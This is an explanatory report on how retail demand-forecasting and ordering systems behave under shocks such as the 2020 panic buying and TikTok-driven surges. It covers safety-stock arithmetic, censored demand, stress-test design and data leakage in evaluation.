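# Testing demand-forecasting and ordering systems against unprecedented shocks, and catching implausible orders

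## How forecasting and ordering systems work, and what a regime shift does to them

In automated replenishment, software decides how much of each product a retailer or wholesaler orders from its suppliers, and when. A forecasting model predicts demand from past sales and other data. An ordering policy, which may be a fixed rule or a learned model, then turns the forecast and current stock into an order quantity. The largest retailers place too many orders for human buyers to handle. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. By October 2025, that policy set the replenishment of every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

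Such models learn from retail history, most of which is ordinary. A lockdown, or a product's sudden popularity on social media, can put them out-of-distribution, meaning their inputs no longer resemble their training data, but the software keeps producing orders.

### From sales record to delivery

*One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) documents a small system of this kind from end to end. The system won the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, in which entrants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of store and grocery product. It starts from three years of weekly sales, with each week marked to show whether the product was in stock. A forecasting model built from decision trees predicts demand for each of the next three weeks. The system needs all three forecasts because of the lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. An order placed at the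 end of one week reaches the shelf two full weeks later, and until then the shop can sell only stock it has already bought.

The program therefore projects how much stock will remain when the new order arrives by adding the deliveries already due to the stock on hand and subtracting the forecasts for the first two weeks. Its target is the forecast for the arrival week plus safety stock, a buffer against forecast error. It orders the difference between the target and the projected stock, or nothing if the projected stock is already above the target. In the competition, this procedure cost 13.2% less than the organisers' benchmark, which combined a moving average with a rule of holding enough stock to cover four weeks.

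Unlike real suppliers, the competition's supplier always delivered in full and on time. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), which describes an ordering system built at Amazon, treats the lead time as random and allows a later order to arrive before an earlier one. It also notes that a vendor may ship less than the retailer ordered, though its simulator leaves this out.

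### How much to order

The size of the safety stock depends on the costs of stocking too much and too little. In the standard treatment, the newsvendor problem, a seller must buy newspapers before knowing the day's demand and cannot reorder. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* derives the best order quantity by asking whether one more unit would pay for itself.

Write Q for the quantity bought so far and F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. The next unit sells only if demand exceeds Q, which happens with probability 1 − F(Q). In that case it avoids the shortage cost, normally the lost profit on a sale. Otherwise it stays on the shelf and incurs the leftover cost, normally the purchase price less whatever the seller can recover. Buying more pays as long as

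shortage cost × (1 − F(Q)) ≥ leftover cost × F(Q).

The two sides balance where

F(Q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + leftover cost).

So the seller should stock to that quantile of demand, which is the median when a unit short costs the same as a unit left over. In retail, shortages usually cost more, so the right quantity is usually above the median, and the difference is the safety stock.

In a simple example, demand for one item averages 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 20, and each week's demand is independent of the others. A unit short costs 4 and a unit left over costs 1, so the quantile is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Orders go out every Monday and arrive two weeks later. This Monday's order arrives at the start of the third week, and next Monday's order arrives only after that week has ended, so everything on hand and on order, including this Monday's order, must last three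 weeks. Caplice gives the general rule in lecture slides from MIT: with periodic ordering, the stock must cover the lead time plus the interval between orders.

Over three weeks average demand is 300. The standard deviation is not 60, because independent weeks partly cancel out. Variances add, which gives 3 × 400 = 1,200, and the square root is 34.6. If demand follows a normal distribution, the 0.8 quantile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean:

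300 + 0.84 × 34.6 ≈ 329.

This is the order-up-to level. The shop compares it with the inventory position, which lecture notes from MIT Sloan define as stock on hand plus outstanding orders minus back-orders (customer orders still unfilled). Each Monday the shop orders enough to bring the inventory position back to 329. On a typical Monday, after the delivery has come in, it has 129 units on hand and 100 due the following week. The position is 229, so the shop orders 100, which brings the total on order to 200.

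A level of 329 is about right because the expected gain from adding another unit is zero there. At 300, the next unit has an even chance of being needed, so adding it gains 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. At 350, that chance has fallen to about 7%, and adding another unit loses 0.63 on average.

| The item in normal weeks | Value |
|---|---|
| Weekly demand, average and standard deviation | 100 and 20 |
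| Demand over the three weeks to cover | 300 and 34.6 |
| Order-up-to level | 329 |
| On hand and on order, after Monday's order | 129 and 200 |
| Average order | 100 |
| Weeks that end with a shortage | about 1 in 5 |
| Average cost per week | about 48 (15 for shortages, 33 for leftovers) |

As long as the forecast doesn't change, each order equals the previous week's demand, and about 95% of orders fall between 60 and 140.

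When unsold stock carries over from week to week, it reduces the next order, and the quantile rule is in general an approximation. Xie and colleagues use one case in which the rule is exact, where demand is independent and identically distributed and customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery. But *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) cites a survey in which only 9–22% of shoppers in physical stores would postpone a purchase. If the others go elsewhere, later deliveries never have to serve them, and a level that allows for a backlog is somewhat too high. For this item the shortage averages about 4 units a week, so the difference is small in normal times. The costs in the table assume that customers wait.

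The rule also assumes that the demand distribution is known. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Marschak, Arrow and Harris, 1951), an early mathematical treatment, assumed random demand "with a known probability distribution". A working system estimates that distribution from past sales, so the accuracy of the 34.6 depends on the sales history used.

### Policies that learn the order directly

Szabłowski's system forecasts first and then optimises. *ORPR* (2025) describes this two-step design as common practice in industry. The alternative is to train a single model that computes order quantities directly from data, without a separate forecast. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) lists projects of this kind at JD.com, Alibaba and Amazon.

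The Amazon policy is a neural network. Its inputs include past demand, product page views, distance to public holidays, prices, stock and outstanding orders, and its output is the order. Madeka and colleagues trained it in a simulator that replays recorded demand. They assumed that the retailer's orders do not affect demand or prices, so the simulator could compute what any other policy would have earned in a past week. In a randomised live trial on 10,000 products over 26 weeks, inventory was about 12% lower under the network than under Amazon's existing newsvendor system, with no detectable change in revenue.

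Madeka and colleagues had the network output the order itself because order-up-to rules are not optimal when sales are lost and lead times vary. Alibaba's design, described by Xie and colleagues, keeps an order-up-to rule. The network sets a target level by weighting recent demand, forecast demand and a constant, and the order is that target minus all stock on hand and in transit, or zero if the result is negative. According to Xie and colleagues, this structure prevents "obvious blunders" such as a large order for a product that is already overstocked. In their offline tests, with the same training method and ten rounds of tuning, the share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher without the structure, even though stock was held about six days longer. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) compares a similar pair of designs for goods that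 spoil.

None of this is a hard limit. Xie and colleagues point out that the network can in principle learn to undo the structure, because the target is itself a learned function of the stock. The structure biases training toward sensible orders, but it may not do so on inputs far from the training data.

A tester can check a two-step system in parts, first comparing the forecast with actual demand, then giving the ordering policy a correct forecast to see what it orders. A network that outputs only the order produces no forecast to check, and *ORPR* notes that learned orders can depart from the textbook policy and be hard to interpret. Alibaba's design falls between the two, because it produces a target level that a buyer can read.

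### What the sales record misses

All these systems estimate demand from recorded sales, which equal demand or available stock, whichever is smaller. If the item in the example has 129 units on hand and customers want 180, the record shows 129, and the missing 51 are called censored demand. In the VN2 data, items were out of stock in about 10.6% of all weekly observations, and recorded sales in those weeks were zero. A model trained on such records without correction forecasts too little demand, which leads to smaller orders and further shortages.

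Sales records can be corrected for stockouts in several ways. Szabłowski treats out-of-stock weeks as missing, so that the zeros do not drag the forecast down. Alibaba extrapolates from the time at which the stock ran out. If the 129 units had sold out by the end of the fifth day, a steady pace would imply weekly demand of 129 × 7/5, or about 181. At Amazon, Madeka and colleagues multiply the page views a product received while out of stock by the rate at which views normally become purchases. At a rate of 5%, 1,020 such views would restore the missing 51 units.

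Each repair depends on an assumption that can fail during a shock. People who look up a product because it is in the news may buy less often than its usual visitors, which would make the page-view method overstate demand. If buyers rush in on the first morning, the pace of sales before the shelf emptied is a poor guide to demand for the rest of the week. Leaving the week out avoids both errors but discards the strongest sign that demand has risen. If a product sells out every week during a surge, a model that leaves out those weeks could have only pre-surge sales to learn from.

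### Regime shifts

A regime shift is a lasting or abrupt change in how demand or supply behaves, so that past data no longer describe the present. If average demand for the item steps from 100 to 160 a week and stays there, data from the earlier weeks become a poor guide, however many weeks there are. A regime shift can also occur while average demand stays the same. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, the order-up-to level should rise from 329 to 358 even though a forecast of 100 is still correct. If instead the supplier's lead time lengthens from two weeks to five, the stock must cover six weeks and the level should be about 641.

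Several more familiar events can look like a regime shift in a sales chart. An outlier is a single odd week. If a local festival raises demand to 180 and it then returns to 100, the old average is as useful as before. A promotion is a change that the retailer makes itself, on known dates and usually with past promotions to learn from. Seasonality repeats, so a model with a calendar and a few years of data can anticipate it. Slow drift makes old data obsolete, but gradually enough for routine retraining to keep up. But in its first week, a regime shift may be impossible to tell from an outlier using sales data alone, and a promotion on a scale the retailer has never tried can take a model as far outside its training data as a lockdown.

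Methods that work for drift can be slow to adapt after a break. Szabłowski lists COVID-19 among the events that change the process behind demand, and his remedy is to give recent data more weight, with 1 for the latest year, 0.5 for the year before and 0.25 for the year before that. A month after a break, the four new weeks would carry about 4% of the training weight in a three-year series. His model also relied more on the time of year than on the latest sales. For forecasts three weeks ahead, the week of the year accounted for 35% of measured importance and the latest week's sales for 0.33%. That suits groceries in ordinary years, but in a March lockdown the week of the year would still push the forecast towards normal March demand.

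Safety stock is also based on forecast errors of ordinary size. The 29 spare units in the example are enough in four weeks out of five. If average demand doubled, they would cover less than a third of one week's extra demand.

### Why held-out data cannot test for a regime shift

Developers usually test a model on data they kept out of training. The simplest way is to hold out observations at random, but this doesn't test how the model handles an unexpected regime shift. The test data can't include a shift if the history has none, and when the history does have one, weeks from after it end up in both the training and test data. Suppose 150 normal weeks are followed by 10 weeks at the new demand level of 160, and a fifth of all the weeks are held out at random. On average, 8 of the 10 new weeks go into training and 2 into the test. The model then has to fill gaps in a period it was trained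 on, whereas the real system had to forecast week 151 from normal weeks alone.

Holding out products instead of weeks has the same weakness. Xie and colleagues trained their policy on 50,000 products and checked it during training on 5,000 others from the same 90 days, so any shock in that period would have been in both sets. Their final test followed the better practice of using a later period, February to April 2025. Szabłowski likewise kept the last 18 weeks for testing, and Madeka and colleagues kept the last 19.

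But testing a system on a later period shows only how it handles the conditions that occurred in that period. The Amazon data end in August 2019, some months before the pandemic. Alibaba's evidence that its policy remains stable through retraining comes from July and August, which Xie and colleagues chose because they are relatively calm. Szabłowski lists stress tests under regime shifts among future extensions.

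More products do not help much either. Madeka and colleagues, who had 80,000 products, prove that the gap between a policy's result on replayed history and its true expected result shrinks with the square root of the number of products. The proof assumes that the products are independent samples, but a lockdown hits thousands of them in the same week. For judging how a policy handles a shock, 80,000 sales histories from one calm period are therefore closer to a single observation, and they contain no shock, which is why it makes sense to construct one as a test case.

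### Wrong forecasts, bad orders and implausible orders

When a shock leaves stock levels badly wrong, different faults may be responsible, and they need different remedies.

A forecast can be wrong but reasonable. Suppose a model predicts 100 units for the week a lockdown begins, and demand turns out to be 300, a miss of ten standard deviations. If nothing in the available data pointed to the lockdown, a careful human forecaster would have missed it too. It is fairer to judge the model on the following weeks, once the evidence has started to arrive.

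A reasonable forecast can also lead to a bad order. Suppose the forecast is correct on an ordinary Monday, but the software counts only the 129 units on hand and misses the 100 due next week. It orders 200 units instead of 100, and the shop ends up with a week's surplus.

An order is implausible if no reasonable belief about demand, stock and cost would justify it. One can check this by calculating the order-up-to level that the order implies. With an inventory position of 229, an order of 1,000 implies a level of 1,229, about four times normal demand over three weeks. That is hard to defend in a quiet month, but it might be sensible during a run on the product or just before a steep price rise by the supplier. An order of 10,000 implies a level 34 times normal three-week demand, and it is difficult to think of any evidence that would support that for an everyday grocery item. Small orders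 can also be implausible. If 20 units are on hand, nothing is on order and customers still want 100 a week, an order of zero makes sense only if the shop means to stop selling the item.

The size of an order is therefore not enough to show whether it is a mistake. The mistaken order for 200 units is plausible because a sensible buyer who expected about a third more demand might place it, so a check for absurd quantities would miss it. A test of the forecasting model would also miss it, because the forecast was right. Finding the fault requires testing the ordering policy itself with a forecast known to be correct.

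## What past lockdowns and viral surges looked like in the data

A test shock needs a size, a speed of onset, a duration and an aftermath. The tester also has to decide which other products see demand change at the same time and whether suppliers can keep up. Lockdowns and viral products since 2020 provide real figures for these choices, though few cases cover all of them.

### Panic buying in Germany, week by week

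Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis, 2020) compared weekly sales of selected products in 2020 with their average from August 2019 to January 2020, and found the first jump in the last week of February. The table below combines figures that Destatis released in April and May. It sets normal sales at 100, which is also what the example item sells in a normal week.

| Week beginning | Toilet tissue | Soap |
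|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 156 | 222 |
| 2 March | 199 | 253 |
| 9 March | 231 | 335 |
| 16 March | 311 | 437 |
| 23 March | 146 | 233 |
| 30 March | 71 | 230 |
| 6 April | 36 | 112 |
| 13 April | 35 | 110 |

Toilet tissue sales reached three times their normal level in the fourth week and were below normal two weeks later. On this scale, shops sold 543 extra units over the five high weeks and 158 fewer than normal over the next three. Households were presumably using up what they had stored. Soap sales rose further and did not fall below normal afterwards. In mid-May they were still 38% above the old average, which suggests that people were using more soap.

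Food sales also fluctuated. Destatis reported that pasta sales were 47% above normal in the week to 12 April and 27% below normal a week later. Easter Sunday fell on 12 April, so ordinary holiday shopping may explain part of that swing.

According to Destatis, German manufacturers produced 80% more disinfectant and 20% more pasta from January to September 2020 than a year earlier, but roughly the same amount of toilet tissue. A factory that had expanded to match the March peak in toilet tissue sales would have been delivering the extra stock during the weeks when shops sold about a third of the normal amount.

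A second wave of buying came in the autumn. According to Destatis' *Coronavirus crisis* (2020), toilet tissue sales stood at 190 on the same scale in the week of 12 October, with soap and disinfectants also well above normal. Destatis then reported 239 and 184 for the next two weeks. A partial lockdown began on 2 November, and by the second week of the month sales had fallen to 13% below the pre-crisis average, according to Das's *Demand For Hygiene Products Decline In Germany*, which used the same official data. Customers had stocked up before the restrictions took effect. A forecasting model given only the lockdown's start date, and trained to predict a rush from that day, would have raised its forecast just as sales fell.

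German toilet paper sales rose by only 8% over the whole of 2020, equivalent to about four weeks of normal sales, according to market research cited in IamExpat's *More flour, less deodorant*. The high weeks in the Destatis figures add up to more than eight weeks of extra sales. The two sources measure sales differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about half of the surge replaced purchases people would otherwise have made at another time.

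### What happened to forecasting and ordering software

There is much less evidence on how the software behaved. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), a report for MIT Technology Review, collected several early cases. At a company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India, a run of bulk orders from retailers broke the forecasting part of its automated inventory system. A consultant who worked with the company told Heaven that nobody had trained the system on such a spike. An online retailer found that its software was ordering stock that no longer matched what customers were buying, a case ScienceAlert repeated from the same report. These accounts show that such failures occurred, but they include no order quantities or costs, so a tester cannot reconstruct what either system did.

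According to Heaven's report, Nozzle, a firm that specialises in advertising on Amazon, tracked the ten most common search terms on the site in several countries. At the end of February, products related to COVID-19 filled these lists in less than a week, displacing phone cases, chargers and Lego. The change peaked first in Italy and then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. A retailer that sells in several countries might therefore get some warning, which a test would remove if it started the shock everywhere on the same day.

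The factors that predict purchases changed too. Nozzle's chief executive told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy. Fast delivery had previously been normal, so a model trained on earlier data would have had few examples of slow delivery to learn from. A supply shock can therefore change demand even for products that nobody is hoarding.

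Walmart's software recommends how much of each product to order, based on stock levels, past purchases and discounts. In *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work during pandemics*, Wetsman reported that these recommendations were changing more often than usual. Demand was also changing quickly, so the frequent changes were not necessarily a fault.

### The Instacart case

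The best-documented case concerns product availability at Instacart, a North American grocery delivery company whose workers, known as shoppers, pick customers' orders from the shelves of ordinary stores. Instacart does not control those stores' stock. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given store. The model does not forecast demand or order goods from suppliers.

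From mid-March 2020, Instacart's estimates of item availability became increasingly inaccurate. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of how well the model predicted availability fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers. Instacart could quickly check its predictions because shoppers mark each item as found or not found.

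It is not entirely clear what the 93% and 61% measure. Vanian also describes the metric as measuring how many items shoppers find, and Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer, mentions that ordered items found dropped by nearly 30% at the beginning of March. If the metric is the share of items found, emptier shelves would have lowered it even if the model had predicted availability as well as before.

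The model had been relying on old observations. Suppose shoppers found the example item on 95% of visits until three days ago and on only 50% since then. With the same number of visits each day, the 30-day average is still 90.5%, while the seven-day average is 75.7% and the three-day average is 50%. Instacart's model was more elaborate than an average, but the engineers similarly shortened the history it used. The interview describes a cut from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days, while Vanian reports a cut from several weeks to at most ten days. Shorter windows increase random error, which is about three times as large in an average based on a tenth of the data.

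The engineers also ran the model every hour (previously every three hours, according to Vanian) and adjusted the settings that control its training. According to the interview, they more than doubled the number of products it scored. To limit the harm from wrong predictions, the app began to hide products that were probably out of stock and applied the purchase limits that stores had set on items such as flour. By early June the metric had recovered to about 85%, still below its level before the pandemic.

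Instacart wrote in a later engineering post that its models react slowly to abrupt changes because they need enough new observations, and that retraining them during a crisis is difficult. The company therefore added thresholds that staff can change without retraining. For instance, if the model gives an item a 0.7 probability of being on the shelf, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 immediately removes the item from sale in the app.

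Instacart eventually replaced the model with one that combines three time scales. The general component estimates an item's normal availability from 7 to 180 days of data, adding data from other stores or similar products when the item has few observations. The trending component measures departures from normal over the past half-day to 30 days. The real-time component uses the latest reports from shoppers and retailers, and applies only to the roughly 1% of items with a report from the past ten hours. Recent data can therefore change an estimate while the model still uses data from ordinary weeks. Instacart reported better results in offline tests and a live experiment, but gave no figure comparable to the earlier 93% and 61%.

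A demand-forecasting model would recover less easily in this way. The example item has one sales figure a week, so a ten-day window contains only one complete observation. The result of an order also appears later, because the goods take two weeks to arrive.

Relying mainly on recent sales can also make forecasts less accurate. RetailWire's *When will predictive models become more predictable?* reports that some months before the pandemic, Walmart began using several years of sales data and giving less weight to the latest year. A company spokesman said the longer history made its forecasts more accurate. In the German data, a model that repeated the latest week's toilet tissue sales would have forecast 311 for a week when actual sales were 146.

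### Conclusions from forecasting research

Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, updated their earlier review of retail forecasting to cover the pandemic, mainly to advise forecasters on how to treat the disrupted sales history. They advised marking some periods as uninformative, including store closures, stockouts and the panic buying that led to those stockouts. Other sales were real but are unlikely to recur, such as the enormous response to olive oil promotions early in the pandemic. Sales of some products, including face masks and hand sanitiser, may have moved to a lasting new level.

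For lasting changes, Fildes and colleagues suggested adding indicator variables to the model. An indicator equals 1 during a particular phase and 0 otherwise, so the model can estimate a separate effect for that phase. Some companies also used the number of COVID-19 cases as a predictor. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to tell temporary effects from lasting ones. In the first weeks of March 2020, sales of toilet tissue and soap were both rising fast, and it was hard to tell from sales alone that only one of them would collapse.

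This advice is sensible for training a forecasting model, but it creates a problem for testing, because the periods a forecaster marks as uninformative are the ones when the system was under the most strain. If the company deletes the data from those periods, or keeps only the corrected history, it loses its best evidence of what a shock looks like. It should keep the original records, including stock levels and outstanding orders, alongside the cleaned version.

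Fildes and colleagues also found that planners' judgement had replaced model forecasts for many products at the start of the pandemic. They considered this inevitable, but warned against abandoning all model-based forecasts too early, since seasonal patterns might survive even when the level of sales had changed. They thought companies were probably weighting judgement and model output poorly. As of September 2021, they could find no published research on COVID-19 effects that focused on forecasting at a single retailer, though they cited a case study of the online furniture seller Wayfair, which combined a statistical model with executives' judgement.

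Researchers have since published some work of this kind, mostly on clothing. *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* (2022) starts with a forecast for a normal season and corrects it using the gap between forecast and actual sales in the first weeks of the crisis. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises* (2025), a study of a Turkish women's clothing retailer, argues for training on normal and crisis data together. Both methods need some crisis data, so neither would have improved an order placed in the week before the shock.

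### Products that went viral

Social media can produce a larger surge than a lockdown, usually in a much narrower range of products. Little Moons, a British brand of ice cream wrapped in rice dough, became popular on TikTok in early 2021, when people filmed themselves looking for it in large Tesco supermarkets. The company told The Grocer that its sales at Tesco in the previous week were more than 700% above an average week in December, and that four days had brought in more than all of December. These claims are consistent, because four days at eight times the normal rate equal about 4.6 normal weeks of sales. Creative Review's *Little Moons on building a cult food brand* reports a 1,300% increase in sales at Tesco over the following weeks.

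At eight times its normal demand, the example item would sell about 114 units a day. The 129 units on hand would last just over a day, but an order placed that morning would take two weeks to arrive. Little Moons did run short. Its co-chief executive told Bustle that shelves were empty at all its retailers, and Convenience Store described an independent shop that still had stock after Tesco had run out. Some of the demand that large chains couldn't meet would therefore have appeared as extra sales elsewhere.

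The brand's sales did not return to their old level that year. The Grocer later reported that annual sales had grown about tenfold, rising by £17.6 million from just under £2 million. Many more stores had started to stock the product, so this figure does not show how much sales rose in any one store. But if a retailer's own sales grew anything like the brand's, it would have ordered far too little by treating the first weeks as an outlier.

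In Iceland, a surge of more ordinary size caused a national shortage because it came at a bad time. A cucumber salad recipe spread on TikTok in the summer of 2024, and DW's *TikTok craze leads to Iceland cucumber shortage* (2024) reported on 30 August that shelves were empty. The supermarket chain Hagkaup told BBC News (*TikTok blamed for hit to Iceland cucumber supply*) that cucumber purchases had more than doubled and that sales of sesame oil, another ingredient, had doubled. Hagkaup doubted that TikTok was the only cause. Children were also returning to school, and some growers had just replaced their plants.

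A purchasing manager quoted in HortiDaily's *TikTok video about cucumber salad has increased the demand in Iceland* estimated that 99% of cucumbers eaten in Iceland are grown there, so importing more would have been a large departure from usual practice. The manager also said that replanting reduces a grower's output for three or four weeks. Prices did not rise, so price would have given no warning to a forecasting model that used it as a sign of scarcity.

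The pistachio chocolate craze developed much more slowly. The Emirati company FIX introduced its pistachio bar in 2021, and a TikTok video made it famous in December 2023. According to Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Chocolate Sparks a Pistachio Crisis* (2025), the price of pistachio kernels had risen from $7.65 to about $10.30 a pound by April 2025. BakeryAndSnacks' *The nut shortage caused by a chocolate trend* (2025) also reports a 20% supply shortfall in the United States, so the chocolate was not the only cause of the price rise.

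The size of the demand surge is uncertain because two reports disagree about how much pistachio exports rose, and neither measures how many chocolate bars people bought. BakeryAndSnacks reports that Iran's pistachio exports to the United Arab Emirates in the six months to March 2025 were 40% higher than in the same period a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Dubai's Viral Chocolate Is So Popular It's Triggered A Global Pistachio Shortage* says they were 40% higher than in the whole of the previous year. If that were correct, the average monthly rate would have risen by 180%.

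The trend has also lasted much longer than a typical burst of panic buying. By June 2026, BakeryAndSnacks' *Pistachio pressure compounded by Iran War squeeze* (2026) described demand for pistachio across a wide range of confectionery, while war disrupted Iranian exports and several major producers reported disappointing harvests. Buyers of pistachio ice cream or pastries could therefore face higher costs and shortages because of demand for a different product, even if their own sales had not surged beforehand.

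### Too much stock after the surge

The most expensive error may come after demand has fallen. Target, a large American retailer, reported in May 2022 that its inventory was 43% larger than a year earlier, although quarterly revenue had grown only 4%. Shoppers were spending less on goods such as televisions and kitchen appliances, which had sold well earlier in the pandemic. In June it announced markdowns and order cancellations and lowered its forecast second-quarter operating margin to about 2%. Some of the increase in inventory came from higher costs and from ordering earlier to allow for slow shipping. The published results do not separate decisions made by software from those made by buyers, so the case shows the cost of overstocking but not whether a particular model failed.

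Longer lead times make this kind of overstock worse. Suppose demand for the example item has settled at 160 units a week, and the shop has raised its order-up-to level to match. If its stock and outstanding orders cover three weeks and demand then returns to 100, the shop has 3 × 60 = 180 units too many, or nearly two weeks of demand. With a 12-week lead time, which goods shipped from overseas might have, it must cover 13 weeks, and the excess is 780 units, or almost eight weeks of demand. The shop has this excess even if it notices the fall at once and stops ordering.

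### The shapes, and the cases missing from the record

The table groups these cases by shape, each of which can become a scenario with adjustable size and timing. Normal demand is 100.

| Shape | Case | Size | Onset and duration | After-effect | Other products and supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike followed by a dip | German toilet tissue, spring 2020 | 311 | Peak in fourth week; five high weeks | Fell to 35 | Pasta and rice also rose, then fell; toilet tissue output stable |
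| Spike followed by a higher level | German soap, spring 2020 | 437 | Peak in fourth week; six very high weeks | Still 138 in mid-May | Disinfectant output rose sharply |
| Repeat spike | German toilet tissue, autumn 2020 | 239 | Three high weeks before a lockdown | Fell to 87 | Soap and disinfectants also rose |
| Sudden surge with lasting growth | Little Moons, 2021 | Over 800, later 1,400, at Tesco | Days; lasted for weeks | Annual brand sales about ten times higher | Large chains ran out |
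| Surge during weak supply | Icelandic cucumbers, 2024 | Over 200 at one chain | Late summer; supplier expected recovery in about a week | No later figures | Sesame oil doubled; growers were replanting |
| Slow build | Pistachio chocolate, from 2023 | No sales figures; kernel price up 35% | More than a year; still strong in 2026 | Spread to other confectionery | Poor harvests, then war |
| Fall after a long high period | Target, 2022 | Inventory 143, revenue 104, against a year earlier | Months | Markdowns and cancelled orders | Home goods affected; slow shipping had encouraged early orders |

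These cases are not a representative sample, because newspapers report surges that empty shelves and brands publicise their most impressive percentages. Iceland's growers' association told BBC News that the shortage would not have been noticeable if the recipe had become popular earlier in the summer, when production was at its height. The same increase in demand would then have received little news coverage.

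Smaller shocks are probably more common, and they can still cause a forecasting model to fail. Inside Retail reports that Amazon kept finding forecast errors for clear backpacks in different parts of the United States. Its model had missed the effect of Taylor Swift's concert tour, where fans needed bags that stadiums would allow. Tests based only on famous cases would include too many eightfold surges and too few local increases like these.

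Censored demand also makes past shocks look smaller than they were. Suppose the German toilet tissue figures were the true demand for the example item, and customers who found none went elsewhere. The shop keeps its forecast at 100 and its order-up-to level at 329. In the five high weeks, customers want 156, 199, 231, 311 and 146 units, but the shop can sell only 129, 100, 100, 129 and 100. It records 558 of the 1,043 units customers wanted. Its highest recorded week is 29% above normal, although demand reached more than three times normal. The German figures are also sales, so demand in March 2020 was probably higher than they show.

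## Building test scenarios for shocks that have not happened

The easiest way to build a shock scenario is to replay a shock that the company has on record. If the product has never had one, the tester can apply a shock from another product or country. To create a shock that nobody has seen, the tester can change a real sales series by a chosen amount, or have a program search for the mildest change that makes the system fail. These last two methods take more work and judgement.

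### Replaying a past shock

In a replay, the tester returns the whole system to its state before the shock, then feeds it the recorded data one week at a time. Besides deleting the later sales figures from the training data, the tester has to restore the earlier versions of the model's settings, inputs and data-cleaning rules, because developers may have chosen the current ones after seeing what happened.

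A replay of a past shock is realistic because demand, deliveries and sales of related products change together as they really did. But it tests only one shock, which the developers already know about.

It also works badly for time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. A retailer cannot remove 2020 from a model that another company trained. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of leakage that spoil a test. In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it included other series from the same period that moved with the test series. A model that was not trained on a shop's toilet tissue sales may still have learned the course of the pandemic from another retailer's figures.

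To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on each of two versions of a collection of 484 series, seven of which were stock market indices. The indices ended in December 2019 in one version and December 2020 in the other. Both models then forecast the American S&P 500, which was in neither version, through the crash of early 2020. Up to 1 May, the model trained on the longer indices had an average error of about 190, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two performed almost equally.

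That is a difference of about 12%, from a few series in a small collection. The effect can be larger when the series are more alike. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership after training only on other kinds of transport. Its error was 43% lower when the training data extended through the test period. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large the effect is in commercial foundation models.

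Direct leakage is hard to rule out as well. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 published foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a forecasting benchmark, compared versions of one model trained with and without data that overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap improved scores in most cases, especially for longer-range forecasts.

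Meyer and colleagues conclude that all test data must be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion, with COVID-19 as its example. By this rule, a good forecast of 2020 does not count as a pass for a model pretrained on data up to 2025. A bad forecast is still informative, because the model failed even though its training data may have covered the shock. If, in the week before the shock, the example item has been selling about 100 units a week and nothing in the inputs has changed, a forecast of 200 for the first week of panic buying suggests that the training data included the event.

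### When past demand can be replayed against a new policy

Testing an ordering policy also requires working out what its orders would have led to. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's simulator does this. The simulator takes demand, prices and lead times from historical records and recalculates everything else. Each week, it adds the orders arriving that week to the stock left from the week before, then calculates sales and remaining stock.

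The method relies on Madeka and colleagues' assumption that orders do not affect demand, prices or lead times. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the same assumption about demand in its formal model of an item with lost sales.

Wang and colleagues compared the simulator with two real deployments of ordering policies, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 products for three months. The simulator started each week from the real stock position and used the demand and lead times that actually occurred. Its estimate of total incoming goods was off by an average of 13.2% in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second. For single products in the first deployment, simulated sales explained 92% of the variation in real sales, but simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders. A simulator like this can therefore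 be useful for estimating total deliveries but a poor guide to whether the policy would have placed a single absurd order. Errors could also build up in a shock test that runs for many weeks without resetting to the real stock position.

A stockout under either the old or the new policy makes the recorded demand less reliable. If the old policy ran out of stock, the recorded demand is censored, and *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) points out that such data are informative only about the range of demand that past stock levels covered. If the new policy runs out in a week when the old one had stock, the demand recorded for the following weeks is no longer right, because some customers would have come back a week later, some would have switched to another shop for good, and others might have bought extra the next time they found the product.

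*gym-invmgmt* (2026), a benchmark for inventory methods, includes scenarios in which good or bad service changes later demand. Across eight such scenarios, a planning method that ignored this effect averaged 57.9% of the result of a reference method with perfect information. The same kind of planning method reached 89.1% when it included how demand would respond.

A model trained on past records may also mispredict what happens when a new policy changes where stock is kept. In an example from *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025), a retailer has ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, so it serves four Los Angeles customers from New York. The record doesn't show what would have happened with stock in Los Angeles.

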